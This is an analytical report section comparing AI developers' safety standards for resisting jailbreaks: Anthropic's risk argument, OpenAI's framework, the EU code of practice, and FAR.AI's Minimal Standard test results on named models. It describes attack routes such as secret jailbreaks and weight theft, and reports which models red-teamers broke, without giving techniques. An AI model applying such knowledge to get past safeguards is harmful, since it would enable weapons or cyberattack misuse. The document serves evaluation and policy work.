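Anthropic judged the other six routes unlikely, including finding or buying a secret jailbreak, misusing a trusted customer's access and stealing the model's weights. It didn't estimate their probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much risk they add in total. If each of six independent routes had a 5% chance of working for some attacker, the chance that at least one worked would be 26%. The company also keeps details of the threat models internal, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it chose the most likely paths.

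Later evidence has weakened parts of the argument, because Anthropic's strongest models lose little ability when jailbroken and a few contractors got unfiltered access for about two weeks. In the argument's favour, CNAS reports that by January 2026 a newer Anthropic defence had withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. AISI introduced its automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the following month.

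Anthropic promised to reassess the May 2025 argument at least once a year. In February 2026 it replaced the policy version that contained this standard. The argument therefore can't show that a current model meets the company's current requirements.

### OpenAI's framework and the EU code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model with "High" capability to have safeguards before release that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no limit on the probability of such harm. A developer that accepts a chance of one in 100 a year and a developer that accepts one in 100,000 could both call their safeguards sufficient.

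The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves even more to the developer. Companies that sign it define their own measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explain how they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin, but the code sets no maximum probability or expected harm. A regulator can check whether a company followed its own criteria, but two companies with the same model could reach different decisions.

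### FAR.AI's minimum

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires developers to protect a model against known, easily found jailbreaks, so that none of them reliably elicits harmful help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI set the bar this low to avoid the question of how much safety is enough. Version 1.0 covers combinations of 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Timm and colleagues argue that a developer has no good excuse for failing the standard, because other companies already use publicly described defences that would be enough to pass.

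In July 2026 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, while testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the failures. The graders' highest false-positive rate in any domain was 7.6%, for chemical weapons, which would produce only about five or six false successes in 72 requests. A jailbreak needs 54 successes to count as universal.

Passing is weaker evidence, because the graders miss many successes and the test leaves out attacks that adapt to the model and models that act as agents. FAR.AI also ran most models at high reasoning effort, which usually makes them harder to jailbreak, so a model that passed could fail at a lower setting. AISI broke pre-release versions of GPT-5.6, and its jailbreak for Fable 5 took only hours, so neither of the models that passed is secure against specialists.

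Passing the Minimal Standard can be weak evidence that a model resists specialists. Suppose, hypothetically, that specialists could break nine of ten models, and four of those nine fail the standard. Specialists could still break five of the six that pass, so passing lowers the probability that a model is breakable only from 90% to 83%, while failing raises it to 100%.

Failing the standard doesn't show how much risk a model adds, because the standard measures how easily people can get the model to comply. A model with little dangerous knowledge could fail and still add less risk than a highly capable model that passes. The pass mark also depends on what the industry already does, so a developer wouldn't be marked down for lacking a defence that every other developer also neglected, even though attackers would benefit from its absence.
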